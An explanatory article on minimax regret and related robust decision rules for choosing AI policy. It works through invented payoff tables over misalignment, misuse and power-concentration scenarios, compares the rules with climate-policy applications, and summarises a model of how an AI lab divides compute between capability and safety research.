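# Minimax regret and other robust decision methods for choosing AI policy

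## Ranking AI policies without agreed probabilities

Robust decision methods are procedures for choosing between options when decision-makers cannot agree on how likely the possible outcomes are. A government deciding how to regulate artificial intelligence is in that position. It can leave developers alone, require tests before release, cap the computing power used in a training run, or fund safety research. The merit of each option depends on which danger turns out to be real and how soon it arrives, and experts disagree about both.

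### What the experts disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected between April 20 and May 11 from a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, though medians from separate questions do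 not strictly combine.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects much greater AI capabilities much sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

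These are different milestones, so the two dates can't be compared directly. The panel's definition includes a cost limit and a majority vote, and a vote may lag behind the event. The AI Futures forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had stated a similar condition in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, saying that their dates hold if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. A panelist who expects governments to intervene would give a later date even without disagreeing about the technology. Wording alone can move such answers by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on a survey by the research group AI Impacts, gives 2042 as the researchers' 50% date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the point at which every occupation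 can be automated.

Still, definitions do not explain the whole gap, because Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires more skill than the panel's AGI but has the earlier date.

Part of the disagreement is about method. The evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that result had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model. They shortened their timelines and began looking for what was wrong with the model. Ramez Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from other data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research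 work than extrapolations from benchmarks imply. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between them in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Estimates of the size of the danger vary just as widely. In the AI Impacts survey, according to Portfolio, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, and 26% gave at least 25%. The answers date from December 2024, only about one in ten of those invited replied, and the sample probably underweights researchers at the leading companies. The question also combines every cause of catastrophe, but a regulator needs to know the cause. Lifland and colleagues, for example, worry both that companies will fail to align a superhuman AI researcher and that China will steal the recipe for training one. Protecting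 a model from theft does not address the risk that it is misaligned.

### Scenarios, payoffs and rules

A policy is an action or package of actions available to the decision maker. A threat model is an account of how AI causes serious harm, such as through misalignment (a system pursues aims that its makers did not intend), misuse by people, or concentration of power. A scenario is one full description of how the world might turn out, including the threat model, if any, dates, the behavior of rival states and anything else that affects the outcome. The scenario set contains all the scenarios that an analysis allows for. The payoff $V(a,s)$ is the value of the outcome that policy $a$ produces in scenario $s$. Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model or the value of outcomes. The dispute over AI timelines is an example,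 because it involves deep uncertainty about both the probabilities and the model.

A toy example with invented payoffs shows how the main rules come apart.

| | No serious danger | Moderate danger |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 10 | 2 |
| Strict rules | 5 | 4 |

The standard method is expected value. The decision maker weights each payoff by the probability $p(s)$ of its scenario and picks the policy with the largest sum:

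$$EV(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,V(a,s)$$

Comparing policies by their expected results requires a single set of probabilities that everyone with a say will accept. In the example, light rules have the better expected result if the chance of danger is below 5/7, about 71%, and strict rules do if it is higher. An expert who puts the chance at 10% and one who puts it at 90% will therefore recommend opposite policies, even though both have calculated correctly. Averaging their estimates with equal weights gives 50%, which favors light rules, but the parties may also disagree about how to weight the experts.

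Maximin drops the probabilities and picks the policy whose worst payoff is highest:

$$\max_a \min_s V(a,s)$$

Maximin requires the decision maker to judge each policy only by its result in its worst scenario. If light rules score 2 in their worst scenario and strict rules score 4, maximin selects strict rules. It would do so even if light rules scored 10,000 in the safe scenario.

Regret measures each policy against what was achievable. It is the payoff of the best available policy in a scenario minus the payoff of the policy chosen:

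$$R(a,s) = \max_{a'} V(a',s) - V(a,s)$$

Calculating regret requires payoffs on a scale where differences are meaningful. It also requires a fixed list of policies, because each policy is compared with the best one on the list. Adding or removing a third policy can therefore reverse the ranking of two others, which decision theorists call menu dependence. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, the economist Giacomo Opocher (2026) suggests thinking of worst-case regret as the most a policymaker could owe if they had to compensate people for every wrong decision.

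Minimax regret picks the policy for which that largest bill is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_s R(a,s)$$

Minimax regret requires the decision maker to care about the size of the worst missed opportunity, whichever scenario it occurs in. Light rules have a regret of 0 in the safe scenario and 2 under moderate danger, while strict rules have a regret of 5 in the safe scenario and 0 under moderate danger. Minimax regret therefore picks light rules, whereas maximin picks strict rules from the same four payoffs.

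Minimax regret differs from maximizing expected value because it ranks each policy by its maximum regret across scenarios. If the parties agreed on probabilities, minimizing expected regret would select the same policy as maximizing expected value, since the benchmark term adds the same amount to every policy's expected regret.

Robust satisficing starts from a standard $c$ that an acceptable outcome must reach. On a finite list, it picks the policy that reaches the standard in the most scenarios:

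$$\max_a \left|\{\,s : V(a,s) \ge c\,\}\right|$$

This method requires the decision maker to state the standard openly and to say how to measure a range of scenarios. With a standard of 4, strict rules pass in both columns and light rules in one. With a standard of 6, light rules pass in one column and strict rules in none. The count also depends on how the analyst divides the scenarios, because splitting one scenario into five variants makes it count five times. Info-gap robustness and RAND's robust decision making (RDM) are more elaborate methods that also look for acceptable results over a wide range of conditions.

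If we add a third column to the table for a severe danger, in which light rules yield −10 and strict rules 3, the regret of light rules there is 13. The largest regret of strict rules is still 5, so minimax regret switches to strict rules. The recommendation changes because the analysis now includes a scenario it had left out, even though nobody has revised a probability. Opocher reports a related complaint from the statistical literature, that the worst case that determines the result is often an extreme distribution that looks implausible in many practical settings. In AI policy, the parties may not even agree on which scenarios are implausible. Any application of these rules should therefore check whether the ranking stays the same when the set of scenarios changes.

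### Two senses of "no-regret"

In policy writing, a "no-regret" policy usually means a step worth taking whichever scenario comes true. Strictly, it means that $R(a,s) = 0$ for every scenario $s$, so no other available policy would have done better in any scenario. This strict condition is very demanding, because a policy can improve on doing nothing in every scenario and still have a large regret in one where another policy would have done much better.

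Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make a proposal close to the loose sense. They argue that some "win-win" measures reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation, and they advise governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while building their capacity to act. If they are right about the costs, these measures would beat inaction in every scenario, which is a good reason to adopt them. But if a severe danger arrived in 2027, strict regulation from the start might have done better, and keeping options open would then have regret above zero. Under minimax regret or any other rule, calling the measures a win-win does not settle how they compare with strict early regulation.

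### How the rules reached AI policy

The statistician Abraham Wald set out the worst-case approach in general form in 1950. Leonard Savage, discussing Wald's work in 1951, proposed measuring regret, the gap between a result and the best one attainable in the same state of the world. Opocher credits Charles Manski with bringing the approach to the choice of public policies in 2004. In the literature that followed, regret is usually a property of a research design. It is the welfare lost, on average over the samples a study might draw, by following the study's recommendation instead of the best policy. RAND, the American policy research institute, developed a different approach, RDM. From the 1990s its researchers ran computer models under many different assumptions and looked for policies that held up across them. Robert Lempert, who works in that tradition, argues in *Decision Making under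 Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that advice built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions under deep uncertainty. He instead recommends using several models, learning, and working out robust solutions with the people affected.

*AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström 2021), an early application to AI, considered how public bodies should decide whether and how to adopt machine learning. Nordström argued that they face "great uncertainty", in which the decision maker has not identified all the options or consequences, or cannot say where the decision problem begins and ends. She attributed this to the vague definition of AI, the uncertain outcomes of using it, and "pacing problems". Great uncertainty is worse than missing probabilities because every formula above requires a complete table of policies and scenarios, which nobody can produce under these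 conditions. Nordström therefore turned to strategies from the argumentative approach in decision theory, particularly how to frame the decision and how to arrange it in time. An analyst who wants to use minimax regret has to do some of that work first, since framing determines which policies and scenarios the table includes.

In 2023, Max Reddel called for simulation models in which governments, companies and citizens each follow their own rules of behavior. A search algorithm would look for packages of measures that do well on several goals at once, and the analyst would then test those packages in tens of thousands of scenarios. Reddel preferred this approach to conventional economic models, which tend to assume equilibrium and perfect foresight and so are poorly suited to abrupt change. He sketched applications to fairness between demographic groups and to existential risk, but he called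 both rough and preliminary, and neither includes results.

Three years later, Dawn Drescher found that the gap still remained. In *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, Drescher (2026) reports having seen many scenarios and probabilistic forecasts about AI but no computational exploratory modeling, which generates thousands of scenarios to find out where a policy fails. Drescher had also seen no models at the operational or tactical level, which might help a think tank decide, for example, which officials to approach within two days of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Drescher proposes shared software, a consultancy or a new think tank to supply both, and acknowledges two risks. If several think tanks build on the same base model, they may all overlook whatever it leaves out. And where governments keep developments secret, the warning signs in a plan may appear only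 when it is already time to act.

Drescher's claim that nobody had done such modeling was wrong by about one study. Researchers have used RDM to test incentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures, which is computational exploratory modeling of an AI policy in the ordinary sense, though its subject is economic. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* documents a simulation from a 2026 research program that traces the feedback between AI capability development, public harm and regulation. A user sets the parameters and sees the projected curves. That alone is not exploratory modeling in Drescher's sense, which would require running the model across a very large number of settings and recording where each policy fails. The remaining applications of robust methods to AI policy are constructed examples, formal models and written scenarios. None of these applications is a counterexample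 at the tactical level.

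## A worked example with three policies and four threat models

Suppose a government must choose one of three policies toward developers of advanced AI. It can pass no new rules. It can introduce licensing, under which only approved developers may train the largest models. Or it can require outside audits and strong security, and let anyone who complies develop advanced AI. The payoffs in this table are invented to show how the method works, and they support no conclusion about real licensing or audits.

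| Payoffs | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 20 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Licensing | 70 | 70 | 20 | 75 |
| Audits and security | 40 | 55 | 45 | 90 |

Higher numbers are better, and a 10-point gap means the same everywhere on the scale. The first three columns are dangers, and the fourth is the world where none of them happens. Licensing does best against misalignment and misuse, because officials can refuse a dangerous training run. It does badly under power concentration, because it leaves the strongest systems with a few approved firms and the officials who approve them. Audits are not the best policy in any column, but they never score below 40.

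The best payoffs in the four columns are 70, 70, 60 and 100. Subtracting each payoff from the best one in its column gives the regrets.

| Regrets | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | No catastrophe | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Licensing | 0 | 0 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Audits and security | 30 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 30 |

Audits are the best policy under minimax regret, with a largest regret of 30. They are also best under maximin, because their worst payoff is 40, compared with 20 for each of the other two policies. If each scenario has a probability of 25%, licensing is best, with an average payoff of 58.75, compared with 57.5 for audits and 52.5 for no new rules.

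Robust satisficing can favor either audits or licensing, depending on the standard. Audits reach a standard of 40 in all four scenarios, while licensing reaches it in three and having no new rules reaches it in two. At a standard of 50, licensing still passes in three scenarios but audits pass in only two, so licensing wins. Audits win at any standard above 20 and up to 40, the two policies tie above 40 and up to 45, and licensing wins above 45 and up to 70. A government using this rule would have to justify its standard as carefully as its payoffs.

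Whether audits win under minimax regret also depends on very few of the twelve payoffs. If an expert persuaded the government that licensing would score 31 under power concentration instead of 20, licensing's largest regret would fall to 29 and licensing would win.

### Changing the scenarios

The next table shows which policy wins under each rule after each separate change to the original four scenarios. The number in brackets is the winner's largest regret, worst payoff or average payoff, depending on the rule.

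| Change | Minimax regret | Maximin | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Audits (30) | Audits (40) | Licensing (58.75) |
| Drop power concentration | Licensing (25) | Licensing (70) | Licensing (71.7) |
| Add a nearly hopeless scenario | Audits (30) | Licensing (5) | Licensing (48) |
| Add a scenario of very large benefits | No new rules (50) | Audits (40) | No new rules (102) |
| Split "no catastrophe" in two | Audits (30) | Audits (40) | Audits (64) |

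Power concentration is the only scenario in which licensing does much worse than both other policies. Dropping it leaves licensing with a largest regret of 25, in the world without a catastrophe, while audits still have 30 under misalignment. Analysts might drop the scenario, without revising any payoff, because it lies outside their agency's remit or because everyone they consulted works on technical safety. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect on the decision as giving it a probability of zero. So a method that uses no probabilities still requires analysts to judge which scenarios are likely enough to include.

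The nearly hopeless scenario is a catastrophe so fast that almost everything is lost under any policy. Having no new rules scores 0, licensing scores 5 and audits score 2. Maximin now picks licensing because of its three-point lead over audits in this scenario, and the other four columns don't affect the choice. The regrets in the new column are only 5, 0 and 3, so each policy's largest regret is unchanged.

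*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes the same contrast in training software agents to navigate mazes. A program that built mazes to minimize the agent's score could do so by putting the goal out of reach, which taught the agent nothing. The paper instead proposes a program that builds mazes to maximize the gap between the agent's score and that of a second agent in the same maze. Both agents fail in an unsolvable maze, so the gap is zero and the program has no reason to build one.

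Minimax regret is much more sensitive to the scenario of very large benefits. In that scenario, no new rules scores 300, audits 240 and licensing 150. Audits therefore have a regret of 60 and licensing 150, so no new rules wins because its maximum regret is still 50. Any added scenario would have the same effect if no new rules did best and both other policies fell more than 50 points short. Minimax regret counts a missed benefit exactly as it counts a harm that a better policy would have prevented, so it is not simply a rule for cautious people. Someone who expects enormous gains from AI can overturn the ranking by adding one column, as can someone who expects an enormous and preventable disaster, though in the other direction.

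The last change splits "no catastrophe" into two scenarios with identical payoffs, say one with an early election and one without. Under equal weights, the total weight on "no catastrophe" rises from 25% to 40%, and audits overtake licensing by 64 to 62. The minimax regret and maximin choices do not change, because a copied column adds no new largest regret or smallest payoff. This is an advantage, since there is no natural way to count possible futures. The advantage is smaller in practice, because people usually split a scenario when its two halves differ, and the more extreme half can then add a new largest regret. For example, splitting "no catastrophe" into an ordinary future and an economic boom could produce the 300-point column.

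### Adding a policy that does not win

We now return to the four original scenarios and add a fourth policy, wide access, under which the government makes the strongest models available to everyone. It scores 10 under misalignment, 5 under misuse, 100 under power concentration and 90 if there is no catastrophe. Its largest regret is 65, so it does not win, but adding it changes which of the other three policies does.

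| Largest regret | Three policies | With wide access |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 50 | 50 |
| Licensing | 40 | 80 |
| Audits and security | 30 | 55 |
| Wide access | | 65 |

Wide access raises the best available payoff under power concentration from 60 to 100, so every other policy's regret there rises by 40. Regret for "no new rules" goes from 0 to 40, still below its 50 under misalignment. Regret for audits goes from 15 to 55, which becomes their new maximum. Minimax regret therefore now selects "no new rules", with a maximum regret of 50, over audits, with 55, although the payoffs of both policies are unchanged.

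The standard objection is that a choice between two policies should depend only on those two policies, a condition decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A minister who prefers audits but switches to no new rules when she hears that wide access is also possible seems confused, since she has learned nothing about what either audits or inaction would achieve. In practice, a lobbyist who wants no new rules could also bring about that switch by proposing wide access, even though wide access itself would not be chosen.

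The usual reply is that wide access is relevant because regret compares a policy with the best the government could have achieved. If wide access is feasible, a government that chose audits would give up 55 points under power concentration, which is more than it thought when it believed 60 was the best possible score. On this view, the minister has learned something about her options, and an official who later has to answer for the decision would certainly be asked about the loss.

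I think this reply is right about what regret means but it doesn't fully answer the objection.

Whether or not wide access is on the list, audits trail no new rules by 15 points under power concentration and lead by 20 under misalignment and 25 under misuse, so these gaps don't explain why adding wide access should reverse the order of the two. The original win for audits also depends on which other policies are listed. If the list contained only licensing and audits, their largest regrets would be 25 and 30, respectively, and licensing would win. Audits come first among three policies only because no new rules, which also loses, sets a high benchmark under power concentration. Inaction is nearly always possible, so it belongs on the list, but other policies may be there only because somebody thought of them.

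A new policy can reorder the others only if it beats the best existing payoff in some scenario. Analysts can partly prevent this by first determining the best payoff any feasible policy could achieve in each scenario, then measuring regret against that benchmark. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) does this for climate policy by computing the best emissions path under each of its models. If those paths are truly optimal, adding another path cannot reorder the rest, though the new path may rank first. AI policy has no comparable models to optimize, so analysts would have to estimate the benchmarks, and the parties may dispute those estimates too.

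### Mixing licensing with audits

So far the government has had to pick one policy outright. Suppose it may instead draw lots, choosing licensing with probability $p$ and audits with probability $1-p$. Its expected regret under misalignment is $30(1-p)$, because only audits have any regret there. Under power concentration it is $40p + 15(1-p)$, or $15 + 25p$. More licensing reduces the first figure and increases the second, so the best mixture makes them equal:

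$$30(1-p) = 15 + 25p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{3}{11} \approx 27\%$$

Both regrets are then 240/11, about 21.8, and the regrets in the other two columns are lower. A lottery with about 27% licensing and 73% audits cuts the largest expected regret from 30 to 21.8.

No other mixture of the three policies does better. If misalignment has a probability of 5/11 and power concentration 6/11, the expected regret is 21.8 for licensing, 21.8 for audits, and 22.7 for no new rules. The expected regret of any mixture is a weighted average of these three numbers, so it is at least 21.8, and the mixture's regret must be at least that high in at least one of the two scenarios.

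These weights also connect the lottery to expected value. A decision maker who held probabilities of 5/11 and 6/11 would be indifferent between licensing and audits and would accept any mixture of them. *Identification Design* (Rosenthal 2026) cites a similar result by Christoph Kuzmics that a person who follows maximin and can randomize acts as if maximizing expected value under some set of probabilities. In the example, the probabilities come from the payoff table, not from evidence about AI. The weights imply that a future without catastrophe has zero probability, but nobody needs to believe this to use the lottery.

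It is less clear what a mixture could mean for a government. It could hold a lottery, but Rosenthal observes that policymakers do not typically randomize over policies. The improvement also exists only before the draw. If the draw selects licensing, the government has a policy with a regret of 40 under power concentration, and it must explain to the public why it left the choice to chance.

Another reading is that 27% of developers are put under licensing and the rest under audits. Doctors can divide treatments among patients this way because one patient's result usually does not depend on what another receives. But a misaligned system from one audited developer could harm everyone, including the customers of licensed developers, so the payoffs of such a split would probably not be the weighted average of the two original rows.

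The third option is a compromise, such as audits for most developers and licenses for the largest training runs. If it scored exactly the weighted average in every column (about 48, 59, 38 and 86), its largest regret would be 21.8 without a lottery. But a compromise is a new policy, and its payoffs might be better or worse than the average. The calculation gives the designer a reason to look for such a policy and a target for it to meet.

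### Steering the choice with accurate evidence

The scenario set can also change because someone controls the evidence. Rosenthal models a researcher who knows the facts and a policymaker who sees only what the researcher discloses. The disclosure must be accurate but can be incomplete. The policymaker treats every state of the world consistent with the disclosure as possible, then ranks actions by their worst case. The researcher therefore determines which scenarios stay in the set by choosing how much to reveal.

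Suppose that, in the table's example, no catastrophe is coming and a well-informed adviser can prove it. The adviser can then get the government to choose any of the three policies without saying anything false. The government passes no new rules if the adviser reveals everything, and chooses audits if the adviser reveals nothing. If the adviser presents evidence that rules out misuse and power concentration but withholds the evidence about misalignment, the largest regrets are 50 for no new rules, 25 for licensing and 30 for audits, so the government chooses licensing.

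The adviser's influence is still limited, because accurate evidence can never rule out the true scenario. If the real danger is power concentration, that scenario stays in the set and licensing's largest regret is at least 40, while the regret from audits is at most 30 in all four scenarios. No accurate disclosure can then make a government that minimizes its largest regret choose licensing.

In Rosenthal's example, a policymaker uses maximin to decide whether to adopt a medical treatment. With the full data, the average outcome is 0.25 without the treatment and 0.125 with it, so the policymaker declines to treat. The researcher then withholds one patient characteristic and discloses only each patient's treatment and outcome. Without that characteristic, the policymaker cannot rule out that each option went mostly to the patients who would benefit from it. The worst-case averages become 0.05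 without the treatment and 0.10 with it, so the policymaker now treats.

His main theorem states that a researcher can get a policymaker of this kind to choose any action, whatever the truth is, if and only if every action has the same worst-case payoff. The invented table fails this condition because its worst-case payoffs are 20, 20 and 40. Treatment-effect models, the statistical models economists use to estimate what an intervention does, satisfy it because, before any data come in, each treatment might give everyone the worst possible outcome. Concealing a single dimension of the data is enough for the researcher to obtain any action.

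Under minimax regret, the result depends on whether the policymaker may randomize. Suppose first that the policymaker must pick one treatment and the researcher discloses nothing. For each treatment, there is then a possible world in which it gives the worst outcome and all the others give the best. Every treatment therefore has the same maximum regret, the difference between the best and worst outcomes, so every treatment minimizes it. This gives the researcher only weak control, because the policymaker may break the tie in favor of a treatment the researcher doesn't prefer.

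The result fails if the policymaker can randomize. With two treatments, a policymaker who tosses a coin picks the better one half the time, so the largest expected regret is at most half the distance between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose that in the true state one treatment gives the worst outcome and the other gives the best. The researcher cannot rule out the truth, so the bad treatment's maximum regret is the full distance under any disclosure, which is always more than the coin toss's. The same argument holds for more treatments, using a lottery that gives each an equal chance. A government that refuses to choose policy by lottery gives up this protection from the tie.

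### When minimax regret finds the successful policy

Minimax regret has a clear advantage over its rivals in one class of problems. Dennis and colleagues assume that every outcome is a success or a failure, that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of payoffs within either group, and that some policy succeeds in every scenario where success is possible. They prove that minimax regret selects such a policy under these conditions.

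To prove this, let $C$ be the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The policy that succeeds wherever success is possible has a regret below $C$ in every scenario, because it and the best policy for that scenario either both succeed or both fail, and two successes or two failures differ by less than $C$. Any policy that fails where another could have succeeded has a regret of at least $C$ in that scenario, so it cannot have the smallest maximum regret.

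Two small examples show how the other rules can fail to pick the successful policy. In the first, one policy scores 0 in both of two scenarios and another scores 100 and −1, where 0 and −1 both count as failures. Maximin picks the first policy because its worst score is one point higher, even though both policies fail in the scenario where the second scores −1. The second example has five scenarios. One policy scores 75 in all of them, which counts as success. Each of five rivals scores 100 in four scenarios and fails with a score of 0 in the fifth, and each fails in a different scenario. With equal weights, each rival has an expected score of 80, so maximizing expected score picks a rival. Other weights lead to the same result, because the rivals' expected scores always average 80 and at least one must therefore exceed 75. Minimax regret picks the reliable policy because its largest regret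 is 25, compared with 100 for each rival.

The theorem does not apply to the AI table. At a success threshold of 50 or 60, every scenario has some policy that succeeds, but no single policy succeeds in all of them. At 70, no policy succeeds under power concentration, and licensing succeeds in the other three scenarios. Yet minimax regret picks audits, which fall short of 70 under both misalignment and misuse. This can happen because the successes, which run from 70 to 100, are separated from the failures, which run from 20 to 60, by a gap of only 10. Audits meet a threshold of 40 in every scenario, but the gap is too small there too, and no other threshold satisfies the gap condition.

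The theorem would apply to AI policy if the parties cared overwhelmingly about avoiding catastrophe and one policy prevented every catastrophe that any policy could prevent. Licensing does not meet the second condition in this example because it helps with two dangers but worsens a third.

### Regret across a hundred climate models

Climate economists have applied minimax regret using payoffs calculated from models. Rennels and colleagues built 100 model structures by combining five accounts of future population and economic growth, two climate models, two accounts of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming. For each structure, they computed the path of emissions cuts that maximizes expected welfare, then scored all 100 paths in every structure. Within each structure, they averaged over uncertain parameters with known distributions. When they ranked the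 paths by largest regret, they assigned no probabilities to the structures.

The minimax regret path reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and then removes carbon from the air. Under this path, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 structures and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C. Across all combinations of path and structure, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches as high as 5°C.

The reason is that emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon too much brings about four times the average regret of emitting that much too little, and about fifteen times the maximum regret. The most extreme cases come from one disputed component, an estimate in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Rennels and colleagues had to cap it because, over a horizon to 2300, it could give some cold countries gains of thousands of times their baseline GDP. Their largest regrets therefore depend partly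 on which damage estimates they included and where they set the caps, much as the choice of policy in the AI example depends on the 300-point column.

They also ranked the same 100 paths by mean regret. The path with the lowest mean regret cuts emissions slightly more slowly than the minimax regret path, reaches zero in the same year, 2050, and waits several decades longer before removing carbon on a large scale. Until 2050, it makes little difference whether the planner minimizes the largest regret or the average one. In the AI table, minimizing the average makes licensing win instead of audits, because the mean regrets are 16.25 for licensing, 17.5 for audits and 22.5 for no new rules.

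A third path maximizes average welfare with equal weights on all 100 structures, and it reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later. Rennels and colleagues present this as a sign that averaging leads to slower cuts than concern about regret does. But the delay cannot come from averaging welfare instead of regret, because on any single list of policies, the one with the highest mean welfare always has the lowest mean regret. The two paths differ because the path with the lowest mean regret was chosen from 100 candidates, each tailored to a single structure, while the path with the highest mean welfare came from a separate optimization across all the structures. Measuring how much minimax regret itself speeds up the cuts would require letting it search the same unrestricted range of paths.

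The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the text. It leaves out most climate tipping points and uses only two closely related accounts of the cost of cutting emissions. Its policies never adjust as governments learn more. This last limit would matter a great deal for AI, where a government could start with audits and move to licensing if the evidence of misalignment grew stronger.

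### Is minimax regret too averse to ambiguity?

Critics of minimax regret say it is maximally averse to ambiguity, meaning that it favors known probabilities over unknown ones as strongly as a decision rule can. They object that following it means giving up large gains, or neglecting far more likely dangers, to guard against one extreme case.

Taken literally, the charge fits maximin better than minimax regret. For example, one bet might pay 1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another might pay 1 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, where nobody knows what share of the balls is red. Maximin favors the coin, since the urn might contain no red balls. Minimax regret ranks the bets equally, because the most either can give up in expected winnings is 0.5, for the coin if every ball is red and for the urn if none is.

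However, the tie disappears if a bet on black is also available and every ball is either red or black. If the urn holds no red balls, a bet on black is certain to win, so the largest regret of a bet on red rises to 1 while the coin's stays at 0.5. The coin is now the minimax regret choice. Whether minimax regret avoids ambiguity therefore depends on which bets are available, so the charge is correct only in some cases.

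The complaint about likely and unlikely dangers is harder to answer. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of no catastrophe is 90% and that the three dangers share the remaining 10% equally. The expected payoffs are then 93.7 for no new rules, 85.7 for audits and 72.8 for licensing. Minimax regret over the four scenarios still picks audits, because it doesn't use probabilities. A government that follows it would give up 8 points of expected payoff for no reason the parties accept.

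Dennis and colleagues prove that almost any sensible ranking of policies, including minimax regret, is equivalent to a ranking by expected payoff in which each policy may have its own set of probabilities. Someone who thinks in terms of expected value will object that the odds of misalignment should be the same for audits and licensing, since the payoffs already include each policy's effects.

Defenders can reply that the 90% example is not a case of deep uncertainty, since the parties agree on the probabilities and could use them. Most real disputes fall between full agreement on the probabilities and deep uncertainty, and the rule can be adapted to them. For example, the parties may agree only on a lower bound for the chance of no catastrophe. An analyst can then compute each policy's largest regret across every set of probabilities that respects the bound. If the bound is 60%, the largest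 regret is 5 for no new rules, 12 for audits and 31 for licensing, so minimax regret selects no new rules. If it is 40%, the figures are 20, 13 and 34, and minimax regret selects audits. The two policies tie at 50%.

Opocher suggests a related change for policy research: recompute the worst case after the data arrive, using only the possibilities that remain. Both changes weaken the charge of extremism because they let evidence shrink the set. But they also bring back some of the original problem, since parties who cannot agree whether the chance of avoiding catastrophe is at least 45% or at least 55% would again recommend different policies.

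## How much computing power a lab should give to safety research

The licensing example used invented payoffs, but Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates them from a model of an AI lab. The model appears in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a working paper revised in November. In the model, a regulator tells the lab how to divide its computing power, or "compute", before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan chooses the division by minimax regret over 13 scenarios.

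### A lab with three uses for its compute

The lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers, in shares $x$, $s$ and $i$ that add up to one. Capability research produces stronger models. The lab's total compute doubles every six months, whatever the regulator decides.

Capability $F$ starts at 0, when AI fully automates coding, and ends at 1, with the Top-Expert-Dominating AI of the AI Futures forecasts. Gan calls this interval the takeoff period. The lab needs four times the compute to double the speed of its capability research. Better models also speed up the research by doing part of it, so by the end of the takeoff the same amount of compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. The lab's compute also grows, which shortens the delay from any slowdown. Halving its research share makes the lab finish 4.1 months late, compared with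 7.5 months if its compute stayed constant.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, $S$. Half of what the lab normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, since it comes from sources such as watching models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

$$\dot{S} = \sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{s/s_0}\right)$$

Here $\dot{S}$ is the knowledge gained per month, $s_0$ is the normal safety share and $\sigma$ is the productivity of safety research. Doubling the safety share raises the monthly gain by only about a fifth.

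The hazard $\lambda$ is the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes, given that it has not struck yet:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

The term $h(F)$ is the danger of running a model of capability $F$ for a month, which Gan calls state risk. Moving to stronger models adds step risk, which is the danger $k(F)$ of each unit of capability gained, multiplied by the speed of progress $\dot{F}$. Safety knowledge $S$ multiplies both risks by $e^{-S}$, so each additional 0.69 units halves the hazard from then on. The cumulative hazard $H$ is the total hazard over the takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$.

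Slowing down capability research can therefore help or hurt. A slower lab knows more about safety by the time it reaches a dangerous level of capability, but it also spends more time at each level, which adds state risk. If safety research is unproductive enough, the added risk outweighs the benefit of knowing more.

The regulator wants to minimize the probability of catastrophe within two limits. Customers' loss of services must stay within a budget, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Gan measures services with an index that rises with model quality and with the square root of the compute used to serve customers. In the main case, the budget is 11.5% of the services customers would have received during the takeoff, which is less than 0.4% of what they would receive over five years.

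### Where the numbers come from

At full speed, the lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The takeoff lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Catastrophe here means that humans irreversibly lose control of AI.

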